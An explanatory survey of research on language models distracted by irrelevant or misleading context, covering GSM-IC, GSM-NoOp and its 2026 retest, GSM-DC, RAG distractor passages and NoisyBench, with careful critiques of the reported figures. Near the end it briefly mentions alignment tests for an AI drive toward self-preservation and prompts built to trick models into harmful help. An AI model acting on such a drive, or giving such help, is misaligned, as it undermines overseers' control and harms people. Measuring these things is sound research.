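# Distraction of Language Models by Irrelevant or Misleading Context

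## What counts as distraction, and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers call it distraction when a model answers a question correctly when given only the question, but gets it wrong once irrelevant or misleading material is added.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In one school arithmetic problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is what she will spend in a year. The model correctly answered $48. When the researchers added that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months, the model multiplied $8 by twelve and answered $96. When a different prompt had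 it split the problem into sub-questions first, it included the neighbour's ten months in its working and answered $960.

### The systems and what goes into them

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context is all the text and images it has when it produces an answer, including instructions, documents and tool outputs. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) describes how the model predicts the next token using attention over all the preceding tokens. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token counts. The question and the irrelevant material around it therefore arrive in one sequence, and the model has to separate them internally.

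Several kinds of system put more into the context than the user's question. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and those steps become part of the context. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and the system adds them to the context before the model answers, to ground the answer in a source. But *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) reports that retrieved passages that don't contain the answer sometimes lead the model to a wrong one.

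An agent is a model that acts over many steps by using tools and reading their results. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* notes that each turn of this loop generates more data that could matter for the next. The harness is the software around the model that decides what enters its context and which tools it can use. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, and puts the standing instructions and tool descriptions under "scaffolding". The broader sense is more useful for discussing distraction, since an agent's mistake may begin with what the harness allowed into the context.

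### The test for distraction

A distractor is material in the context that does not change the correct answer. A model is distracted when adding a distractor makes its answer worse.

Experimenters first have to make sure that the added material does not change the correct answer. Shi and colleagues checked their sentences by hand. Gao and colleagues used a second model, gpt-4o-mini, to screen each candidate passage and discarded any that contained the answer, even in paraphrase, because such a passage might help the model being tested.

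A model can also answer the same prompt differently from run to run by chance, so one changed answer is weak evidence of distraction. For this reason, Anthropic runs several trials of each task when it evaluates agents. Shi and colleagues instead removed most of the randomness by having the model always choose its most probable next token.

Added text also makes the context longer, and length alone may harm performance. Gao and colleagues controlled for this by fixing the total length and changing only the text that filled it, from a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky to passages on the subject of the question.

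### Random distractors, hard distractors and misleading cues

A random distractor is text on an unrelated subject, such as an arbitrary Wikipedia passage placed beside a question about tax. A hard distractor, which some papers call a hard negative, resembles the material needed to answer the question. In an example from Amiraz and colleagues, the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the passage gives the birth date of his eldest son, Robert (August 1, 1843). It has the right surname and the right kind of fact but does not answer the question.

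In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) test the two kinds separately and split the random kind into unrelated documents and unrelated chat histories. Results for one kind may not hold for another. An agent with an unrelated conversation about holidays in its context has a different problem from one whose search returned ten documents that are related to the question but don't answer it.

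A misleading cue, such as a false hint or a false statement, points to a wrong answer. Some papers count this as distraction too. *CaliDist* (2026), which uses a model's reaction to distractors to estimate how far its confidence can be trusted, includes among them an authoritative assertion of the form "Wikipedia claims the answer is". Unlike the sentence about shampoo, this assertion offers evidence, and a sensible reader may be right to give it weight even though it is false.

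How far a hint should move a model depends on how sure the model already was. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the correct one a 60% chance, and a source that is right nine times in ten names the wrong one. The wrong answer now has a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, so a perfect reasoner would switch to it and be wrong. If the model had started out 99.9% sure of the correct answer, the same hint would raise the wrong answer's probability only to about 0.9%, and switching would be a mistake. A changed answer alone therefore doesn't show whether a model that follows a false hint is reasoning badly or trusting a source that usually deserves it. If the change comes from an irrelevant detail like the shampoo, the model is reasoning badly.

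The boundary between irrelevant and misleading context is not always sharp. Amiraz and colleagues classify a passage as distracting when it offers a wrong answer with a disclaimer ("may have been built"), which is close to a misleading cue. A true but irrelevant detail can also act as false evidence once it enters the reasoning. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) examines models that read both images and text, and reports that wrong answers mention the irrelevant cue much more often than right ones do. This is a correlation, but it fits the soap problem, where the neighbour's ten months were attributed to Maria.

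### What an ideal reasoner would do

Decision theory sets a standard for how much harm irrelevant text should do: none, if reading it costs nothing.

Someone who maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof of this theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

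Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates it with a race between two evenly matched horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so each bet loses 50 cents on average and the best choice is not to bet. But horse A has a three-quarters chance in rain, horse B has the same chance in sunshine, rain and sunshine are equally likely, and an accurate weather forecast is free. After reading it, you bet on the favoured horse and expect ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2, which is a gain of 25 cents. In general, writing E for what you might learn, f for the acts open to you and EU for expected utility:

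Σ p(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, proves in a few lines that the left side is never smaller. The two sides differ only in the order of summing over the possible findings and choosing the best act. Choosing an act for each finding cannot give a smaller total than keeping one act for all of them, since you could choose that same act every time.

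When the information is irrelevant, the same act is best whatever you learn, so the two sides are equal. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, expected utility is the same as expected accuracy. An ideal reasoner therefore has the same expected accuracy on the soap problem with or without the neighbour. If adding irrelevant information lowers a model's accuracy across thousands of such problems, this shows a limit in how the model processes what it reads.

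Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Good claims only that you cannot foresee being worse off for learning something. You may still be unlucky and learn something that misleads you, so the theorem allows for misleading cues. In another of Neth's examples, a charming stranger at the racetrack offers a tip. The stranger may be lying or clueless, so you learn only that the stranger said it. An ideal reasoner can listen safely because it gives the tip no more weight than the stranger's reliability justifies.

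The theorem also requires the reasoner to be certain of handling the information properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The theorem fails for him. Neth argues that rationality can require people who think they might update badly to refuse free and true information. Anyone who deploys a distractible model is in much the same position, so keeping text away from the model can be rational.

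Finally, processing the information must take no time or effort, which is rarely true for people. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, start from the same result in designing screens for the engineers at NASA's Mission Control who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. Showing one more sensor reading typically adds no work for the computer, but it slows and confuses the engineer, who may have to decide quickly whether to stop a burn.

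School maths problems seldom contain irrelevant sentences, so a sentence's presence is some evidence that it matters. This partly excuses models for using a sentence that could plausibly change the answer, but it doesn't justify the answer of $96, because nothing the neighbour buys changes how long Maria's bar lasts.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems without added text and 60 of the same 100 with it. Its accuracy has fallen by 20 percentage points. The relative drop is that loss divided by the original accuracy, 20/80, or 25%. Shi and colleagues instead divide the accuracy with added text by the original accuracy, which gives 60/80, or 75%, and call the result normalized accuracy.

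The ranking of models can reverse depending on whether the drop in score is measured in points or relative to the score without distractors. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on eleven sets of tasks, with and without distractors. Two of the models compare as follows.

| Model | Average score, no distractor | Average score, hard distractors | Percentage points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
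| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 29.8 | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 26.1 | 80.6% |

Gemini lost more points, but the DeepSeek model's relative drop was more than twice as large. The drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models that the paper's abstract reports is the DeepSeek model's, which is small (eight billion parameters) and was weak to begin with. The figure is also large because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which one very low score drags down, and this model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests with hard distractors. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative drop of about 45%.

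When experimenters write many variants of each problem, each with a different added sentence, they must also choose how to calculate accuracy. Shi and colleagues call the average accuracy over all variants micro accuracy, and the share of problems a model solves under every variant macro accuracy. If a model is tested on ten problems with ten variants each and fails ten of the hundred variants, its micro accuracy is 90%. Its macro accuracy is zero if it fails one variant of each problem, but 90% if all ten failures are on the same problem.

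The share of problems for which a model answers every variant correctly is the better guide to how reliable it is on a given problem, but this share falls as the number of variants grows. Shi and colleagues used 4,000 variants of 100 problems in their main tests, about 40 for each. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering each variant correctly would get all 40 right only about two-thirds of the time. Reports of a low share on this measure should therefore include the number of variants per problem.

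Amiraz and colleagues measure how distracting a passage is, rather than how well the model scores. They give a model a question and an irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer from the passage or abstain. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model does not abstain, so if it would abstain with probability 0.3, the effect is 0.7. The measure takes little compute because the model does not need to write an answer. However, a model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory, so they use this measure only to rank passages for the same question.

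### The question about combat

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used "friction" to mean the small difficulties that pile up in war until simple acts become hard. The fog of war is the uncertainty commanders face when they must decide from reports that are late, partial or false.

One argument is that the friction and fog of war will confuse AI agents as they do human forces, because models are easily distracted. If an irrelevant sentence about shampoo can make a model get an arithmetic problem about soap wrong, an agent that has to act on radio traffic, sensor feeds and contradictory reports should do badly.

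The soap problem alone is not enough to support the argument. Current models would have to share the weakness, and the clutter in the experiments would have to resemble what reaches a headquarters. Irrelevant reports are distractors and false ones are misleading cues, but a broken vehicle or a late convoy is neither. Models also have to be compared with people under the same load, and people fall well short of the ideal reasoner. Information overload, in which more information arrives than a person or system can process in the time available, is an old problem for commanders. Horvitz and Barry cite one psychological study in which people surrounded by distractions could not hold and reason about more than two concepts at once.

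## Reasoning problems with irrelevant sentences added

The soap problem comes from GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), a set of problems that Shi and colleagues built in 2023. Later experiments either borrow its design or deliberately depart from it.

### GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They drew 1,000 problems at random and kept 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these take two steps, and the others take up to seven. They added one sentence to each problem, just before the question, by filling in the blanks of a template. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost a total of 13 tickets. The added sentence might give her neighbour's shoe size, or the distance her father rides to the bus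 station every day. Filling the blanks in different ways produced 58,052 variants, and they tested 4,000 of them.

The main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Its prompt included one worked example with the steps written out, which leads the model to write out its own (chain-of-thought prompting). It solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the variants, a relative drop of about 24%. It solved every variant of only 6 of the 100 problems. A related model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, fell from 80.0% to 68.4% and solved every variant of 9 problems.

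A problem counted toward the 6% only if the model solved all of its roughly 40 variants, so the other 94% includes every problem with even one failure. If the model had an independent 72.4% chance of solving each variant, it would solve all 40 variants of a problem about twice in a million tries. It did so for six problems, so errors were much more common on some problems than on others.

Shi and colleagues' choice of problems probably makes the drop look larger than it is. The same prompt solved only 60.3% of ordinary GSM8K problems but 95% of the chosen set, so the set was selected from the model's successes. The model will have only narrowly solved some of these problems, and any change in wording might make it fail. Shi and colleagues could have measured how many by including a comparison that changed the wording without adding irrelevant sentences.

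### Which added sentences did the damage

The templates varied the added sentence in three ways: whether it was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem. The accuracies below are for chain-of-thought prompting.

| Added sentence | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
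|---|---|---|
| On the problem's topic | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| Off topic | 80.7% | 72.9% |
| About someone connected with a character | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| About a stranger | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| Number of a different size | 74.6% | 69.6% |

Topic mattered most for both models. An on-topic sentence, which is a mild form of hard distractor, lowered code-davinci-002's score by about 32 points. Even an off-topic sentence about shoe sizes lowered it by 14 points, although some of that drop may have occurred because the model had only narrowly solved the original problems and any change could disrupt it. The other two factors had smaller effects, and a familiar character made no real difference to text-davinci-003's average.

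### What an instruction and a majority vote recovered

Shi and colleagues then added the line "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt. This raised code-davinci-002's average accuracy on the variants from 72.4% to 77.8%, and the number of problems it solved under every variant from 6 to 15. A worked example containing an irrelevant sentence raised average accuracy about as much, to 76.8%.

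Voting helped more. The researchers drew 20 answers to each problem, with some randomness so they would differ, and took the most common one. This raised accuracy to 88.1% on the variants and slightly, to 96.0%, on the clean problems, so the loss from the added sentence shrank from 22.6 points to 7.9. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems. The model could therefore almost always find the right solution, but the irrelevant sentence made it less likely to do so on any one attempt.

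Combining voting with the prompt that splits a problem into sub-questions gave the best result, 93.4% accuracy. That prompt gave the wrong answer of $960 for the soap, but it was generally the most robust. Even with voting, it solved every variant of only 45 of the 100 problems.

More elaborate prompts did not always help. Using four worked examples instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but lowered it from 70.8% to 69.4% on GSM-IC problems with more than two steps. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information also helped less when the irrelevant text was a natural part of the passage. On questions about football match reports, where most of the report is irrelevant to any one question, it raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 67.4% to 68.9%. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to the instruction's effect in practice, because match reports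 are closer to the text that working systems process than maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added.

### GSM-NoOp and the five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They also created GSM-NoOp, a further set of questions with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

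In a well-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, giving each eight worked examples before the question. The table shows some of the scores on GSM-NoOp next to the scores on the same templates without the extra clause.

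| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Percentage points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 | 17% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 | 75% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 | 78% |

The drop of "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points and is for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that scored 83.7% on the original GSM8K questions. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the smallest relative drop. The tiny Gemma 2B lost the fewest percentage points, falling from 8.2% to 4.7%, because it could solve few of the problems to begin with.

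Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. In school math problems, a remark that singles out some of the fruit usually means you should subtract them, so the model does. The researchers also saw models treat any mention of a discount as a cue to multiply, whatever the context.

The paper's strongest support comes from an experiment that changed the worked examples. Each model was given eight solved versions of the question it was being asked, all without the irrelevant clause. A solver who understood those solutions would see that the new clause plays no part in solving the problem. In the main comparison, scores stayed about the same. However, some models that did worse on ordinary problems improved considerably when given the solved versions, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about language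 models in general.

The errors alone don't show that a solver isn't reasoning. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and some adults, worse at solving problems, and few people would conclude that those children and adults couldn't reason. School problems also seldom contain irrelevant sentences, so a solver may assume that the five small kiwis affect the answer.

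This excuse is more plausible for some clauses than others. Another question is what Liam should pay now for school supplies at today's prices, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291. The o1-preview model reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90, which no sensible reading of the question supports. A third question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models answered $39, the difference for the items left after the donation. A careful person might well wonder whether the questioner wanted that figure.

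### The 2026 retest

In March 2026, researchers outside Apple repeated the experiment to see whether this kind of ambiguity explained the result. They tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper came out and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model) and Claude Opus 4.6 (then a frontier model).

Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the GSM-NoOp set, so Qu and Gomes (2026) could not use the original questions for their retest in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Instead, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 questions, using the published examples as a guide, and 945 of the results were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted these clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and actually relevant, and judged only 117 of them, about 12%, truly irrelevant.

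On all 945 questions, the drop in accuracy was close to the one in the original paper. On the 117 that passed the audit, none of the models lost more than about two percentage points:

- GPT-4o had lost about 32 points in Apple's test. On the audited questions its loss was too small to distinguish from zero.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 also showed no loss that the researchers could distinguish from zero, although it is a small model.
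- Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same result, on clauses that it had written itself.

GPT-4o did badly in 2024 but did well once the auditor had removed the doubtful clauses. Because the model was the same both times, the change in its result came from the choice of clauses. The retest is therefore not evidence that newer models no longer have the problem, though the researchers concluded that the original findings no longer describe frontier models.

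The audit is open to question because a language model, GPT-5.5, decided which clauses were irrelevant. If it tends to treat a certain kind of clause as relevant, other models may too, so rejecting those clauses could remove the very distractors the test was meant to contain. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that the goods had been on sale at a different price last month, which most people would ignore if asked what they cost now, but accepted one about unpaid days off in an earlier month. Claude Opus kept 36% of the same clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the two auditors' verdicts agreed only modestly better than chance. However, the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either auditor, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness alone.

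The audited set is also small. On 117 independent questions, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score from about 91% to 99% by chance, and the range is wider here because several questions share a template. The retest can rule out a loss of 30 points on plainly irrelevant clauses, but not a loss of three or four, which would matter to anyone who relied on thousands of answers.

The retest shows that a large part of the GSM-NoOp effect can come from clauses whose irrelevance is debatable. It can't show how many of Apple's own clauses were like this, and only the release of the original set would settle the question.

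A second reconstruction makes it unlikely that ambiguity is the whole explanation. Qu and Gomes wrote their own version of GSM-NoOp, had people check the clauses, and ran it on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run). They also made a control set whose added clauses were neutral descriptions of the same length with the same numbers. The irrelevant clauses still caused enough failures for them to trace the fault to the stage inside the model where it selects which operations to perform. This agrees with the kiwi answers, where the arithmetic was correct but included a subtraction that didn't belong. Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the result is only weak evidence about them.

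### More distractors and longer problems

A single added sentence introduces very little irrelevant text. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls both the number of distractors and the number of steps in the solution.

A program draws each problem as a graph, with points for quantities and arrows showing which quantities depend on others. It marks the path to the answer, adds quantities that the answer does not need, and turns the graph into sentences. In one short example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The problem also includes irrelevant statements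 about the Engineering Campus and Seafood Supermarkets, some of which give quantities calculated from the relevant ones. These distractors are hard to tell from the useful statements because they have the same form and share names and numbers with them.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 solution steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Under their main score, step accuracy, a solution counts only if every equation in it is correct and uses only quantities that the model has already defined.

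On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta scored 43% with one distractor and 19% with fifteen, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Both lost 24 percentage points, which was 56% of Grok-3-Beta's one-distractor score and 92% of GPT-4.1's.

These scores understate how often the models' final answers were right. GPT-4.1 scored 26% with a single distractor, which is too low for distraction alone to explain, since the older GPT-4o solved 88% of the hardest clean problems in Mirzadeh and colleagues' set. Two features of the scoring probably account for much of the difference. The problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so the correct number of Meat Markets is 1 instead of 16. A solution also counts as wrong if it contains an error in any step, even when the final answer is right. Yang and colleagues report that final-answer accuracy fell considerably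 less than step accuracy, although it also declined with more distractors.

The decline was steeper for problems with longer solutions. Yang and colleagues describe it with a power law, in which the error rate is roughly proportional to the number of distractors raised to an exponent. For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent was 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. If this relationship held, doubling the number of distractors would multiply the error rate by about 1.08 for two-step problems and 1.40 for five-step problems.

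The larger exponent cannot hold over the whole range. Grok-3-Beta made errors on 57% of five-step problems with one distractor, and with that exponent the formula would predict errors on more than 200% of them with fifteen. The actual rise, from 57% to 81%, corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. The finding that distractors reduce accuracy more on longer problems may well be right, but the formula is unreliable for predicting the effect of a hundred distractors. Adding distractors also lengthens the text, which may account for some of the decline in accuracy.

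### A hundred and twenty-eight irrelevant rules

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, added more than a hundred distractors to some problems, and many of their models were hardly affected. They tested sixteen open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each problem contains four rules that form a chain (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), one starting fact, and a question about whether the end of the chain is true. They scattered between 1 and 128 unrelated rules around the chain. All the names were random strings, so a model could not draw on knowledge of the world.

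Six of the sixteen entries are reported as scoring 100% with 128 irrelevant rules: Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which appears twice because it was run on two machines. Phi-4-mini, Gemma 4 E2B and a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters fell to 80% at 128 rules, and Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% at 32. The weakest result was 65% at 64 rules, from DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model that did worse than several models without reasoning training.

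The results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict. Several small models coped with 128 distractors on a four-step chain, which is about as deep as the longer GSM-DC problems, yet GPT-4.1 had trouble with fifteen distractors on GSM-DC. But the distractors differ. The irrelevant rules used by Islam and colleagues share no names with the chain, so a model that starts from the given fact and looks for the next rule that mentions it will never use them. In GSM-DC, irrelevant quantities depend on relevant ones, so a model that follows every available connection will follow irrelevant ones too. The scoring also differs, because Islam and colleagues ask for one word and ignore the working.

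The correct answer to every distractor problem was "True", because the chain always led from the fact to the conclusion, so a model that answered "True" without reading the problem would also have scored 100%. In another part of the benchmark, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a middle link of the chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Gemma 3 scored 0% and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 0.3%, usually because they still answered "True". The prompt had not told them to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions, so this is weak evidence that they missed the conflict. Still, it means that their perfect scores on the problems with irrelevant rules prove little.

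The reasoning models' results are more convincing. On the contradictory problems, gpt-oss-20b gave the required answer 73% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 43%, so neither was simply repeating "True". Both answered every problem correctly with 128 irrelevant rules. However, each score on the problems with irrelevant rules comes from only 20 trials. A model that answered all 20 correctly could have a true accuracy as low as about 84%, and DeepSeek-R1 14B, which scored 65%, could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The benchmark included no frontier models.

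### Several unrelated problems in one prompt

A 2026 experiment tested frontier models in a harsher setting. Researchers put several unrelated problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, into one prompt. They asked the model to solve them all but scored only the last, so the earlier problems served as random distractors.

Accuracy on the last problem fell by 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.2% for GPT-5.4 and 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell by roughly 7% to 11% for five open-weight models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones.

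The model can ignore a sentence about shampoo, but it has to solve the earlier problems here. By the time it reaches the last one, its context also holds its working on the others, and it may have used effort that it would otherwise have given to the problem that counted. This is closer to the situation of an agent that handles one task after another without clearing its context. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no measurable loss on the audited clauses in the retest but had the largest drop here, so how well a model handles a single irrelevant sentence is a poor guide to how it will do when it also has to work through the surrounding material.

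## Long contexts filled with distracting documents

In a RAG system, the search itself returns distracting text, and much more of it than the shampoo sentence or the five small kiwis that researchers wrote into their problems. Gao and colleagues note that systems that research a subject on their own routinely gather more than 100,000 tokens before they answer.

### Why a search returns near misses

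The search in a typical RAG system has two stages. First, a model converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things, and the system fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A second model, the reranker, then reads the question together with each fetched passage and ranks the most promising ones first. Both models score how well a passage matches the question, but a passage can match closely without containing the answer, as the birth date of Lincoln's son does for a question about Lincoln's birth.

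In May 2025, Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the answers to 4,700 questions from four public collections, set aside every passage that contained the answer, and measured how strongly each remaining passage distracted a model. Higher-ranked passages were more distracting, and reranking the results made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more so. The researchers argue that whatever makes a search rank an irrelevant passage highly can also mislead the model that reads it. If they are right, a better search will give the model fewer irrelevant passages, but those will be harder to recognize as irrelevant.

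### The cost of one distracting passage

As a formula, the distracting effect that Amiraz and colleagues assign to an irrelevant passage p for a question q is:

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(the model abstains, given q and p)

Most passages score close to 0 or 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, 72% of them fall below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Passages rank in much the same order across models, but a passage that misleads one model may hardly affect another. For the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a passage which says that many people wrongly believe Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage scored 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B, a small model, and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers asked which film has the song, the Falcon model named *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the passage called this belief a misconception and another passage in the context gave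 the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

The researchers then put the right passage and a distracting one into the same prompt and averaged accuracy over both orders. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

| Model | Right passage only | With a passage scoring below 0.2 | With a passage scoring above 0.8 | Points lost to the high-scoring passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
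| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |

Every model lost between 6 and 12 points when given a single high-scoring passage, even though the prompt also contained the answer. The largest model lost about half as much as the smallest ones. The researchers picked these passages for their high scores, so the losses show the possible effect of a bad search result rather than an average one. All seven models date from 2024.

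Claude wrote four kinds of distracting passage for each question. On average, passages that gave a wrong answer with a hedge such as "may have" were the most distracting, and passages that only covered a related subject were the least. However, for about half of the questions, the top irrelevant search result after reranking was at least as distracting as any passage produced by another method.

### NoisyBench

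NoisyBench, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, covers a wider range of tasks by combining eleven existing tests. Three involve answering questions from documents, and three involve reasoning about contest mathematics, graduate-level science and logic. Another three test what the researchers call alignment, such as whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. In the last two, the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline.

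Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: alone, with unrelated documents, with unrelated chat histories, and with a hard distractor. For most tasks, the added text is more than 12,000 tokens. All seven models are reasoning models, ranging from one with four billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025).

The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over the eleven tests, first as the harmonic mean the paper uses and then as the arithmetic mean.

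| Condition | Harmonic mean | Relative drop | Ordinary mean | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 77.8 | – | 80.2 | – |
| Unrelated documents | 70.8 | 9.0% | 74.2 | 7.5% |
| Unrelated chat histories | 62.5 | 19.6% | 67.3 | 16.1% |
| Hard distractors | 48.0 | 38.3% | 57.0 | 28.9% |

The order is the same with the harmonic mean and the ordinary mean, but the losses are smaller with the ordinary mean because very low scores affect it less. Removing only the shop test would shrink the headline drop of "up to 80%" for the small DeepSeek model to about 51%, even with the harmonic mean.

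The scoring rules also differ between tests. On the two customer-service tests, the score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of a set number of attempts. On the other nine, it is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, with eight attempts by default. A model that a distractor misleads in most attempts can still score well under the second rule, so those nine tests probably understate how often a single answer is wrong.

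The losses varied widely across both tasks and models. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, whose questions require combining several documents, and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the shop test, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on contest mathematics. Five of the seven models dropped to between 26 and 33 on MultihopRAG, while gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-R1 from 70.0 to 63.3. These two also held up better than the rest on MuSiQue, a similar test. They may be more robust, but they are also the only two that Lee and colleagues ran through the hosting company Together AI, so a difference in set-up could be responsible.

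Larger models in the Qwen3 family were generally more robust than smaller ones, but the versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters did almost equally well. Unrelated chats did the most harm when they came after the question, because models then tended to answer the last message instead.

Lee and colleagues cite the wrong numbers for their claim that random distractors are enough to undo a model's alignment. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, but in their results table 60.5 is the score with hard distractors. Gemini scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats. The 33.7 they cite for DeepSeek-R1 also came with hard distractors, and that model scored 87.0 with random documents.

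Random chats did lower Gemini's score on a different alignment test, from 84.4 to 53.7. That test uses multiple-choice questions meant to detect a drive for self-preservation. But on prompts built to trick a model into giving harmful help, Gemini refused more often with unrelated documents (49.0% on average) than without distractors (38.1%).

### Whether the distractors changed the right answer

NoisyBench takes the distractors for its three document tests from the original tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the distractors for the reasoning and alignment tests, with instructions to make each problem harder without changing its answer. A language model then checked whether each distractor was consistent with the question and whether it gave away the answer. These checks removed 2.7% of the samples.

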